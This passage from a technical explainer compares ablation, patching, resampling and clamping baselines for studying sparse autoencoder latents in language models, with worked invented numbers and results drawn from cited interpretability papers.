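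This helps when the question is how the model tells a missing name from a present one. One of the circuits reached 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 latents, few enough to inspect by hand. The dictionary circuit relied heavily on latents that fire on repeated tokens, whether or not the repeated token is a key. Caples and colleagues inferred that the model would make a mistake if a requested name appeared as a value instead of a key. They built such a prompt, and the model gave "Traceback" a probability of only 7.8%, against 66% for the digit 1. One prompt is limited evidence, but it confirmed that the full model makes an error they had predicted from the circuit.

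Mean ablation doesn't show which of the latents that stay the same across the prompts are needed to produce "Traceback" at all. The model presumably predicts an error message only because the text is a Python session, so the "is Python" latents may be indispensable. Mean ablation supplies them at full strength without listing them in the circuit. The fewer than 20 latents reported are therefore what the model needs in addition to everything that stays the same across the prompts, and they may not be enough to do the task alone.

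Whether a latent enters the circuit also depends on the experimenter's choice of prompts. If half of them had used another programming language with different error messages, the "is Python" latents would have varied and might well have entered the circuit. An experimenter can zero these latents one at a time to study them without rewriting the task.

Position averages also require a template. Caples and colleagues write that they would have to use zero ablation on ordinary text, where positions have no fixed roles. An average over all positions would still be available, but for a sparse latent it would usually be close to zero, like the 0.36 in the Paris example.

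### OpenAI's defence of the mean

The most explicit defence of mean ablation is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which studies neurons rather than latents. The team trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest cases. Each neuron therefore has few enough connections for a researcher to follow individually. To find the circuit for a task, an algorithm deletes as many neurons and channels as it can while the model still performs well. Deleting one means freezing it at its average over the pretraining data, which consisted of Python code.

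Gao and colleagues defend using the average against three objections from proponents of an earlier method called causal scrubbing. Under that method, if a component is irrelevant to a task, an experimenter should be able to give it any value it takes on other texts without harming performance.

| Objection to mean ablation | Answer |
|---|---|
| It can put the model in unnatural internal states. | This matters only if the circuit depends on the deleted parts, and then it should do harm far more often than good. |
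| It can affect performance unpredictably. | This adds noise and probably makes circuits look worse on average, but is unlikely to make them look better than they are. |
| It removes variation that the model may rely on. | Ablating the circuit itself and keeping the rest ruins performance, so the circuit does contain parts that matter. |

They also concede that mean ablation is the easier test. In early experiments, their circuits performed much worse when deleted parts took arbitrary values from the pretraining data.

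One argument for mean ablation is that it finds parts of a circuit that patching between matched prompts would miss. In one task, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, which varies between pairs, so patching between them misses the part of the model that copies the name to the final token. Replacing that part's activations with their average over pretraining data removes the name, so the circuit has to include it. But because all the pretraining data is Python, anything common to all Python code remains in the average, much like the "is Python" latents in Gemma.

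The weakest answer is that unnatural states rarely help. That is plausible for deletions chosen at random, but a pruning algorithm tries many combinations and keeps whichever ones work. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments and then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 parts got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the pruning had evidently assembled the behaviour from parts that normally do something else.

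That experiment used zero ablation, so it does not show that averages would fail in the same way. The researcher had switched to zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits with the same performance. In hindsight, the researcher suggests that averages might have been more faithful to the model, though the circuit would have needed about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

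Caples expected the opposite in Gemma, with larger circuits under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The two claims are compatible because one uses an average over a single task's prompts and the other an average over all of pretraining. A task average supplies everything the prompts have in common, which leaves the circuit less to compute, while a pretraining average supplies little that is specific to the task. In either setting, a smaller circuit alone is not a reason to prefer the baseline that produced it.

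The concern about searching also applies to latents, since Caples and colleagues trained an algorithm to choose which ones to keep. They also ran the reverse test, setting the whole verb-agreement circuit to its averages in the full model. This reduced the logit difference to zero, so the model does use those latents, but they may play a different part in the full model than in the pruned one.

### When the latent is the thing measured

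An independent researcher got opposite results from zero and mean ablation in Gemma-2-2B. The researcher ablated attention heads and measured the effect on a latent, the reverse of the usual setup. The latent fires when a recent word or phrase repeats, as on the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair of tokens, A then B, and after a gap A again, so that the model should predict B. The researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time, setting each head's output either to zero or to its average over the same sequences.

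| Head in layer 12 | Latent's activation after zeroing the head | After setting the head to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

The researcher had half drafted a report, based on the zero-ablation results alone, that head 3 drives this latent. But no head reduced the latent at all when mean-ablated. Ablating head 6 reduced a different latent by about 30% under both methods, so the two methods do not always disagree.

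The researcher attributes this to the unnatural state that zeroing a head creates, which would matter less when zeroing a latent. The numbers also fit another explanation. Head 3 may help activate the latent by adding a vector that is roughly constant across the sequences, and only zeroing the head would remove that vector.

Every test sequence contained a repeated token, so a signal that means "this token has appeared before" could be constant across them and remain in the average, as the "is Python" latents do. Averaging the head's output over similar sequences without a repetition would help distinguish the explanations. The percentages come from a single run on one layer of one model, and the researcher warns against relying on their exact values.

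## What changes when the value comes from another prompt?

A latent's average can be a value that the latent never takes. Copying the value from another prompt, called the donor, avoids this because the model has produced that value. In resample ablation, the experimenter draws donors at random and averages the results over many draws. In counterfactual patching, the donor matches the test prompt in all but one chosen respect. The same latent can have very different effects under the two procedures, because random donors remove whatever is particular to the test prompt, while a matched donor changes a single fact about it.

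### Averaging effects instead of activations

Mean ablation averages the latent's activation over a set of texts, inserts that average and runs the model once. Resample ablation inserts one donor's activation per run and averages the effects of the runs. If the metric changes in proportion to r − z, the two methods give the same result. Otherwise their results can differ greatly.

The plural latent from the earlier example has activation 4 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones. Its mean activation is 2, while half of the random donors supply 4 and half supply 0. Suppose the latent's full contribution on a plural sentence adds 1 point to the logit difference.

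| How later layers respond to the latent | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its activation | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only to activations above 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Equally to all activations above 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Resampling gives half the loss in every row because half of the donors also have plural subjects and leave the latent unchanged. The −0.5 is an average of runs with no change and runs with the full loss, so the spread between runs is worth reporting too. Probability and KL divergence add another source of disagreement because neither changes in proportion to the logits.

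### A sparse latent usually draws a zero

Suppose the "European landmark" latent fires on 1% of tokens in a general corpus, with an average activation of 5 when it fires. Of 100 random donors, about 99 supply 0 and lower the logit difference on the Eiffel Tower prompt by 1.2. One supplies about 5, more than the latent's original 4, and raises the logit difference by 0.3. The average effect is −1.185, the same as with the corpus mean of 0.05 and close to the −1.2 from zero ablation.

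The rare large values matter more on prompts where the latent is inactive. On these prompts, 99 of 100 donor prompts change nothing, and one adds 5 units of a landmark latent to a text that may have nothing to do with landmarks. In the invented model, that addition raises Paris relative to Rome by 1.5. The average effect is 0.015, but the standard deviation between draws is about 0.15, so an experimenter would need about 100 draws to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect.

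In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar noise when they resampled whole attention layers. They replaced a layer's output in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on 15 other factual prompts. On average, this removed nearly all of the layer's direct contribution to the predicted token, but results varied widely between donor prompts. A sparse latent would need many more donors, because one that fires on 1% of tokens has about an 86% chance of being silent on all 15, which would make the experiment identical to zero ablation.

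When an experimenter resamples many latents at once, it also matters whether the replacement activations share a donor. Drawing each latent's activation separately usually combines values that have not occurred together, which copying them all from one token of one text avoids. For example, with 1,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, separate draws would turn on about ten unrelated latents at every edited token.

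One way to avoid drawing zeros is to sample only from a latent's positive activations and leave the latent unchanged where it is inactive. Delisle and Tan compared this rule with ordinary resampling in their study of cancelling latents. For each baseline, they ranked latents by how much damage ablating them did, then counted how many of the top 50 had a close counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random seed.

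| Baseline | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5% | 13% | 6% | 87% |
| Mean | 4% | 10% | 6% | 86.5% |
| Resample from all activations | 4% | 6% | 0% | 73% |
| Resample from positive activations | 83% | 50.5% | 52% | 90% |
| Resample from positive activations at similar positions | 87% | 75% | 52% | 92.5% |

Ordinary resampling gave rankings about as unstable as zero ablation, which is expected if most draws are zeros. Positive draws gave much more stable rankings, plausibly because a positive value keeps some of the latent's contribution and so disturbs the balance between cancelling latents less than a zero would. In Qwen and Gemma, the resampling rows cover only a preselected part of the latents.

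Positive draws test whether the latent's exact strength matters, given that it fires. A latent that later layers treat as an on/off signal could have almost no effect under this rule, even if the model relies on it heavily. Stable rankings therefore don't make positive draws the better test of importance.

### A donor that differs in one respect

Suppose the landmark latent has activation 3.5 on "The Colosseum is in the city of". Patching that value into the Eiffel Tower prompt lowers the logit of Paris from 3 to 2.75 and the logit of Rome from 1 to 0.9. The logit difference falls from 2 to 1.85, a change of −0.15.

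This supports only the conclusion that the latent contributes little to the choice between Paris and Rome on this pair of prompts. It would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the latent, since zeroing it has eight times the effect.

The result depends on the donor prompt. The latent would presumably be inactive on "The Brooklyn Bridge is in the city of", so patching from that prompt would set it to 0 and lower the logit difference by the full 1.2. Patching from the Colosseum prompt has less effect because the latent hardly distinguishes the Colosseum from the Eiffel Tower.

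Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show that what patching finds depends on the donor prompt. Patching from an Italian version finds where the model represents the language of the text. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. If the two prompts instead end in "in the city of" and "in the country of", patching finds the parts that determine which fact about the landmark to recall.

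The same choice comes up in other tasks. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, takes Miller and colleagues' point that the ablation determines the task and applies it to donor prompts. It uses one kind of donor that changes the symbol of the correct answer and another that changes the content. A component that matters only for matching an answer to its letter could easily show an effect with one kind of donor and not the other.

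Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt when exploring, because they help identify what each component responds to. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend donor prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. A narrow donor would leave some of that information intact outside the circuit, so the circuit could pass the test without supplying it.

Token positions in a matched donor prompt also have to be aligned with those in the test prompt. "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum" may have different numbers of tokens, and a latent that fires at the end of one name has to receive its value from the end of the other. An experimenter who copies by position number could take the value from the wrong word, where the latent is inactive, and wrongly conclude that the latent is irrelevant.

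### Patching in both directions

Patching can start from either prompt. In noising, the experimenter runs the prompt that shows the behaviour and inserts a value from the one that does not. This tests whether the original value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts a value from the prompt that shows the behaviour into the one that lacks it, to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

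When only one latent is patched and its effect is linear, patching in either direction has an effect of the same size. Patching the Colosseum's 3.5 into the Eiffel Tower prompt lowers Paris relative to Rome by 0.15, and patching the Eiffel Tower's 4 into the Colosseum prompt raises it by 0.15. The two directions give effects of different sizes when parts of the model depend on each other.

Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical AND circuit needs both inputs, A and B, to produce its output, while their OR circuit needs only one. Noising one input breaks only the AND circuit, and denoising one input restores only the OR circuit. Both inputs affect the output only through a third part, C, so patching C always has an effect. Noising the parts one at a time therefore reveals all three in the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, while denoising reveals all three in the OR circuit but only C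 in the AND circuit. An experimenter who patched latents one at a time in a single direction could miss two of a circuit's three parts.

Real OR circuits usually compensate less completely than this. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work as showing about 70% compensation. Noising would then still show about 30% of the original effect, which is enough to notice but would understate what the layer normally does.

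A second example from their guide shows how denoising can overstate the importance of a late component. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The donor prompts for noising are random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's value from the intact prompt already reflects what the head did.

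A late latent can restore a behaviour for the same reason. Its copied activation carries the result of the earlier computation into the new prompt. A successful patch shows that this result is enough for the remaining layers to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show which earlier latents produced the result.

### Corrupting a prompt with noise

Early work on where models store facts often used no matched prompt. Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, such as those of "The Eiffel Tower", and looked for layers whose clean values restored the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". They patched layers and attention heads, not latents, and always in the denoising direction.

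Researchers restored groups of adjacent MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which had supported the idea that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle layers. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

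The choice also changed which attention heads stood out when GPT-2 Small had to complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three heads known to copy the answer and three of the four that steer those heads away from the repeated name. Noise detected none of the copying heads and two of the steering heads. It also suggested that one head harmed performance, though earlier work had found that it helps.

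The attention patterns may help explain this. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the correct name, on average. After token replacement, the pattern was the same but with the names swapped, as it should be when the answer changes. Under noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the steering heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it under noise.

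Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution, in internal states unlike those that ordinary text produces. If so, noise would break some of the model's mechanisms as well as remove information. They call the evidence tentative and don't claim that the results under noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

A matched donor reduces this risk for latents but doesn't eliminate it. The copied value and the values of all the other latents are each ordinary, but the combination may not be. Suppose a latent fires only on the Colosseum. Patching its value into the Eiffel Tower prompt leaves latents for both landmarks active at the end of one name, which ordinary text would rarely cause.

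### Swapping one city for another

The most widely used test of swaps between prompts is the benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which measures whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions set part of the model to values that no input would produce, and they avoid this by using values from another prompt.

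Suppose a set of latents represents a city's continent. The experimenter runs "Paris is in the continent of" and gives these latents their values from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". With the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The benchmark scores these requirements separately and averages them:

score = ½ (share of target facts that change to the donor's + share of other facts that stay the same).

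The second requirement rules out the trivial solution of swapping the whole internal state. *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, reports that in Gemma-2 2B this swap fails to separate a city's country from its continent and language, because it carries everything over.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran this test on four public autoencoders. They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 Small predicts correctly, and trained a mask to select which latents to swap. For comparison, they swapped individual neurons and directions that a supervised method had learned from the swaps. The results below are percentages for layer 1, where the aim was to change the country and keep the continent.

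| What they swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Latents, OpenAI's autoencoder | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Latents, Apollo Research's two autoencoders | 84 and 86 | 24 and 33 | 54 and 59 |
| Latents, Joseph Bloom's autoencoder | 49 | 36 | 43 |

The best autoencoder changed the country almost every time but lost the continent in about half of the cases. It did about as well as the neurons here and slightly worse in layer 5, where it scored 70 to their 73. The supervised directions show that the two facts can be separated in the model's internal state. In the unmodified model, a swap that did nothing would score at least 50 because it would keep every continent, so the lowest scores in the table indicate damage.

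Some of that damage probably comes from the missing error term. Chaudhary and Geiger fed the autoencoder's reconstruction to the rest of the model without adding that term back. Even before any swap, the model retained 95% of its knowledge of the cities with OpenAI's autoencoder, but only 56% with Bloom's. A low score can therefore result from a poor reconstruction as well as from a poor choice of latents.

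Keeping the error term can also lower a swap's score. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, normally adds the error back after editing latents but leaves it out for RAVEL, because including it often reduced the score by about 0.02. This is probably because the error term still comes from the Paris prompt, and any information it carries about Paris counteracts the values from Tokyo.

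An autoencoder can score high on RAVEL even if training barely changes its decoder directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B in the usual way and others whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points. The first group scored 0.72 on RAVEL and the second scored 0.73. Autoencoders with entirely random decoder directions still scored about 0.6.

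"Close" allowed an angle of up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning, so the 0.73 doesn't show that random directions are as good as trained ones. But the 0.6 suggests that, with more than 70,000 latents available, a trained mask can select some combination that carries much of the difference between Paris and Tokyo. A successful swap is therefore evidence about the selected set, but only weak evidence that any one latent in it corresponds to something the model uses.

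### Swapping singular for plural

Delisle and Tan's version of the test uses far fewer latents and keeps the error term in place. They generated sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject rather than another nearby noun. One donor changed the subject's grammatical number, and a control donor changed only the other noun's. A swap counted as successful if the first donor switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and the control did not.

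For each model, they took the 50 latents with the largest zero-ablation effects on general text and selected the five that shifted the verb most when swapped. They repeated this after excluding latents aligned with the direction of the extreme internal values, which had produced the misleading cancellation effects.

| Model | Success, original top 50 | Success after the exclusion | Success after the exclusion, edit doubled |
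|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 79% |

In three of the four models, swapping the latents that did the most damage when zeroed never switched the verb. A large zero-ablation effect on general text is evidently a poor guide to which latents carry a particular distinction. In Gemma, swapping a single latent succeeded 64% of the time, almost as often as swapping five, so one latent seems to carry most of what these swaps can transfer.

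The last column is not strictly counterfactual patching, because doubling the edit moves the latent twice the distance to the donor's value. If the latent's activation is 4 on the test prompt and 0 on the donor, the doubled edit sets it to −4, which the autoencoder never produces. The higher success rates show that the edit had the right direction, but moving the latent only to the donor's value was often not enough to change the answer.

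The error term may be one reason for that weakness, since it can still carry the original subject's number. When Delisle and Tan left it out and edited only the reconstruction, success after the exclusion rose to 34% in GPT-2 and 67% in Pythia-1.4B. The error term may not explain the whole increase, because that experiment also selected latents directly by their success rate and kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The same method mostly failed at completing a sentence with the right name, where no model exceeded 13%. The latents they selected at one layer apparently carry little information about which name is right.

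### When a swap opens a new route

Swapping in a value from another prompt can also produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, illustrates this with a state whose parts have different roles.

Suppose an internal state has three coordinates. The first depends on the city, with a value of 0 on the Paris prompt and 2 on the Tokyo prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the answer, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. The third carries the city to the output. An experimenter swaps the two prompts' components along the direction that weights the first two coordinates equally.

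The difference of 2 in the first coordinate becomes a change of 1 in each of the first two coordinates. This activates the second coordinate, which can change the answer to Tokyo's even though the third coordinate, which the model normally uses, still has its value for Paris.

A latent with such a decoder direction could pass a swap test and also look right to someone reading the texts on which it fires. On ordinary text, another latent or the error term would have to cancel its contribution to the second coordinate, and the swap would break that cancellation. Zeroing the latent on the Tokyo prompt would break it too, so a second baseline might not reveal the problem. The survey recommends checking the natural pathway directly, which here would mean testing whether the second coordinate ever varies on unedited prompts.

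## What does holding a feature at a chosen active value show?

The baselines so far take their values from a rule or from data, but in clamping, the experimenter chooses the value, c. Suppose the highest recorded activation of the invented "European landmark" latent is 12. Clamping it at 12 on the Eiffel Tower prompt raises its activation by 8, which adds 4 to the logit of Paris and 1.6 to the logit of Rome. The logit difference therefore rises from 2 to 4.4.

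Adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction is a similar edit, but it ignores the latent's current activation. The two edits are therefore identical only when the latent is inactive.

| Activation before the edit | After clamping at 12 | After adding 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 |

Clamping a latent gives it the same value on every prompt, so it no longer carries any information about the input, even when that value is high. Adding a fixed amount to the latent instead preserves its variation between prompts.

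Papers often use "feature steering" for both clamping a feature and adding to it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) both clamp. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model, cites *Scaling Monosemanticity* for its method but describes that method as adding a constant. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also cites *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but its formula adds a multiple of an activation. A steering strength of 5 can therefore mean different edits in different papers.

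### Choosing the value

The table shows common targets on the Eiffel Tower prompt, assuming that the latent's average activation when it fires is 5 and that 99% of its nonzero activations are below 9.

| Target | Value | Logit difference | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean when active | 5 | 2.3 | 0.885 |
| 99th percentile when active | 9 | 3.5 | 0.967 |
| Highest recorded activation | 12 | 4.4 | 0.987 |
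| Five times the highest | 60 | 18.8 | above 0.999 |
| Minus the highest | −12 | −2.8 | 0.006 |

The row for 60 assumes a linear relationship that probably wouldn't hold in a real model. Guo and colleagues found that first-order predictions failed for most of the latents they raised to five times the maximum.

The mean over tokens where a latent is active is the natural value for studying it at its ordinary strength. A high percentile represents strong activation that still occurs in real text. The maximum is set by a single token, can only increase as the experimenter searches more text, and depends on the kind of text. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, recorded one latent's activations on 176,000 tokens each of biology exam questions and web text. The highest activation was 10.88 on the questions and 2.6 on the web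 text, so "five times the maximum" could mean 54 or 13.

Researchers use multiples of a feature's maximum activation because smaller values often do little. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that interesting results usually required values outside the range seen in the autoencoder's training data. The team mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

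The suggested explanation is that the experiments changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents normally fire together. A text about the Eiffel Tower might activate latents for Paris, France and tall buildings as well as one for the tower itself. If this explanation is right, setting one latent to a very high value is a crude substitute for activating the others too, because it puts the whole change along a single decoder direction.

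An alternative is to activate a group of latents at ordinary strengths. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps a group of hazard-related latents at one or two times their mean activation on true-positive cases. Overall, the paper concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors, even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. A value based on real activations is easier to interpret, but it may still not change the model's behaviour.

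### Activating a latent that was off

Suppose the prompt is "My favourite city is", the landmark latent is inactive, and Paris and Rome have equal logits. Clamping the latent at 12 adds 6 to the Paris logit and 2.4 to the Rome logit, for a logit difference of 3.6. So the latent can make the model prefer Paris, but it played no part in the model's original answer because it was inactive.

Even on prompts where a latent fires, an effect from clamping it doesn't show that the model relies on the latent. Suppose later layers respond only to activations above 10, and the latent almost never exceeds 6 on real text. Clamping it at 12 would change the output, even though the latent hardly ever affects the output on real text.

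The best-known demonstration of clamping dates from May 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers clamped this latent at ten times its maximum activation on a prompt where it had been inactive, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a version of the model, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours as a research demonstration.

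This was good evidence that the latent can make the model write about the bridge. The researchers had named the latent only from the contexts in which it fired, so the output tested their interpretation. The output was weaker evidence about the latent's ordinary function, because the clamped value was ten times the highest value they had recorded.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's response, objects to naming latents after their strongest activations, because the Golden Gate Bridge latent usually fires on text unrelated to the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that weaker activations also occur for other landmarks and similar bridges, but argues that the largest activations matter most to the model's behaviour. If weak activations do have another function, clamping the latent at ten times its maximum is unlikely to reveal it. Clamping it at its mean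 active value would be a better test.

Clamping a latent in both directions can add information, as another example from the same paper shows. This latent fires on many kinds of errors in computer code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. With the latent at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. With the latent at −5 times its maximum, the model was given code containing a misspelled variable and produced the result the code would have given without the mistake. With the same negative clamp and a marker for a new line of code at the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly, though the researchers warn that this depended on details of the prompt.

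The invented error message shows that the latent can produce an error response. The negative clamp doesn't establish that the model needs the latent to detect mistakes, because the edit goes far beyond removing it. Setting the latent to zero would test that more directly.

### Reading a dose-response curve

Testing a range of values gives a dose-response curve, which shows how the effect changes with the latent's strength. The experimenter should also measure damage to unrelated text at each value. The invented curve below continues the landmark example in a model whose response stops being linear at high values.

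| Clamped value | Logit difference | Prediction loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

Between 0 and 12, each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the logit difference, so any two values in this range would lead to the same conclusion about the latent. The curve then flattens, and by 60 the model is failing on unrelated text too. An experimenter who tested only 120 might conclude that the latent barely raises the logit for Paris relative to Rome, when the edit had actually broken the model.

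In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda plotted effect against damage for an anger-related latent in GPT-2 XL. They added multiples of its decoder direction at one token of a prompt beginning "I think you're". They measured effect by counting the continuations that contained angry words, and damage by the prediction loss on ordinary text. At a given loss, the latent produced more angry continuations than the steering vector in which they had found it. Such a plot lets researchers compare latents whose activations are on different scales. The angriest continuations still seemed coherent, even though the added vector was about 30 times the latent's original contribution.

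Anthropic's follow-up study measured the damage from steering 29 latents related to social bias and politics, at factors from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on a general knowledge test held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If the units are the same as in the earlier paper, a factor of 5 is five times the highest recorded activation, so the model's internal states may be unusual even where this test detects little harm.

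Within that range, the latents also had effects that their names did not suggest. Moving a "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by about 22%, compared with 4% for a latent about immigration. Anthropic concludes that the contexts in which a latent fires do not reliably predict the effects of steering it. These side effects would not appear in a curve for one chosen behaviour.

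Some latents have little effect until they cross a threshold, which can be well within their ordinary range. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, found this in a model that encodes three-dimensional shapes rather than language. They reduced latents from their natural activations to zero in steps of 5%, repeated this 848,000 times across 53,000 objects, and measured how badly the model reconstructed each shape. The error typically changed little at first, rose steeply over a short interval, and then levelled off. Latents with a larger total effect had more step-like curves.

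For such a latent, a small reduction can suggest that it is unimportant, while a slightly larger one has almost the same effect as zeroing it. Testing a single intermediate value could therefore give either result. Language models may behave differently. The same sweep, from a latent's natural activation down to zero, would show whether they do without using values above the observed range.

### Latents that respond and latents that promote

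A latent can respond strongly to a concept without making the model write about it. Arad and colleagues distinguish input latents, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output latents, which promote particular tokens. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens its decoder direction would promote most if it were fed straight into the model's final layer. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

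For the output score, they amplified the latent by a factor of 10 on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the highest-ranked token from the list. They scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Few latents scored high on both.

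| | "Primary" latent, layer 8 | "Hair" latent, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate amplification | a fluent sentence about a teacher | a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair |
| Strong amplification | mostly repeats "school" | repeats "hair" |

Strongly amplifying the "primary" latent makes the model continue as though the previous word had been "primary". Arad and colleagues count moderate amplification as having no effect, but the sentence about a teacher may be a weaker form of the same response. The latent makes words that follow "primary" more likely, but its output score is close to zero because the score counts only the latent's own tokens, such as "Primary".

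Selecting latents by output score improved steering. Continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the latents that scored at least 0.9. Some of this gain comes from using the same list for both the selection and the test. The AxBench benchmark is a fairer test. In it, another language model judges whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction.

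| Method on AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, previously published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement relies on the previously published scores. Compared with the researchers' own rerun, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) later supported the general point, finding across several tasks and steering methods that choosing latents purely by how their activations correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal.

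Whether a latent promotes a concept can also depend on the prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, studied two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. Both features fire on the word "green" and favour green-related tokens. When the model had to name the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

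The feature that had no effect turned out to connect to later features for numerical colour codes. When Goel and colleagues asked the model for the code for green, steering that feature negatively changed the answer to the code for blue. A test on one neutral prompt, like the one used for the output score, could easily miss such a specialised role.

### Unlearning with negative values

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models and found that setting latents to zero was ineffective. They got results only when they clamped each latent to a negative value on the tokens where it fired and left it at zero elsewhere.

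One latent in gemma-2b-it fires on text about natural selection, mutations and adaptation. On a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the correct answer was A.

| Clamped value | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | no noticeable change, A stays above 0.99 |
| 0 to −5 | very little change |
| −10 to −15 | the probability of A starts to fall and that of C rises |
| −18 to −20 | the probability of C passes 0.99 |
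| beyond −20 | the answer stays the same and loss on web text rises steeply, though it remains small |

Accuracy on unrelated exam questions did not drop at values down to −30. The edit was therefore fairly selective.

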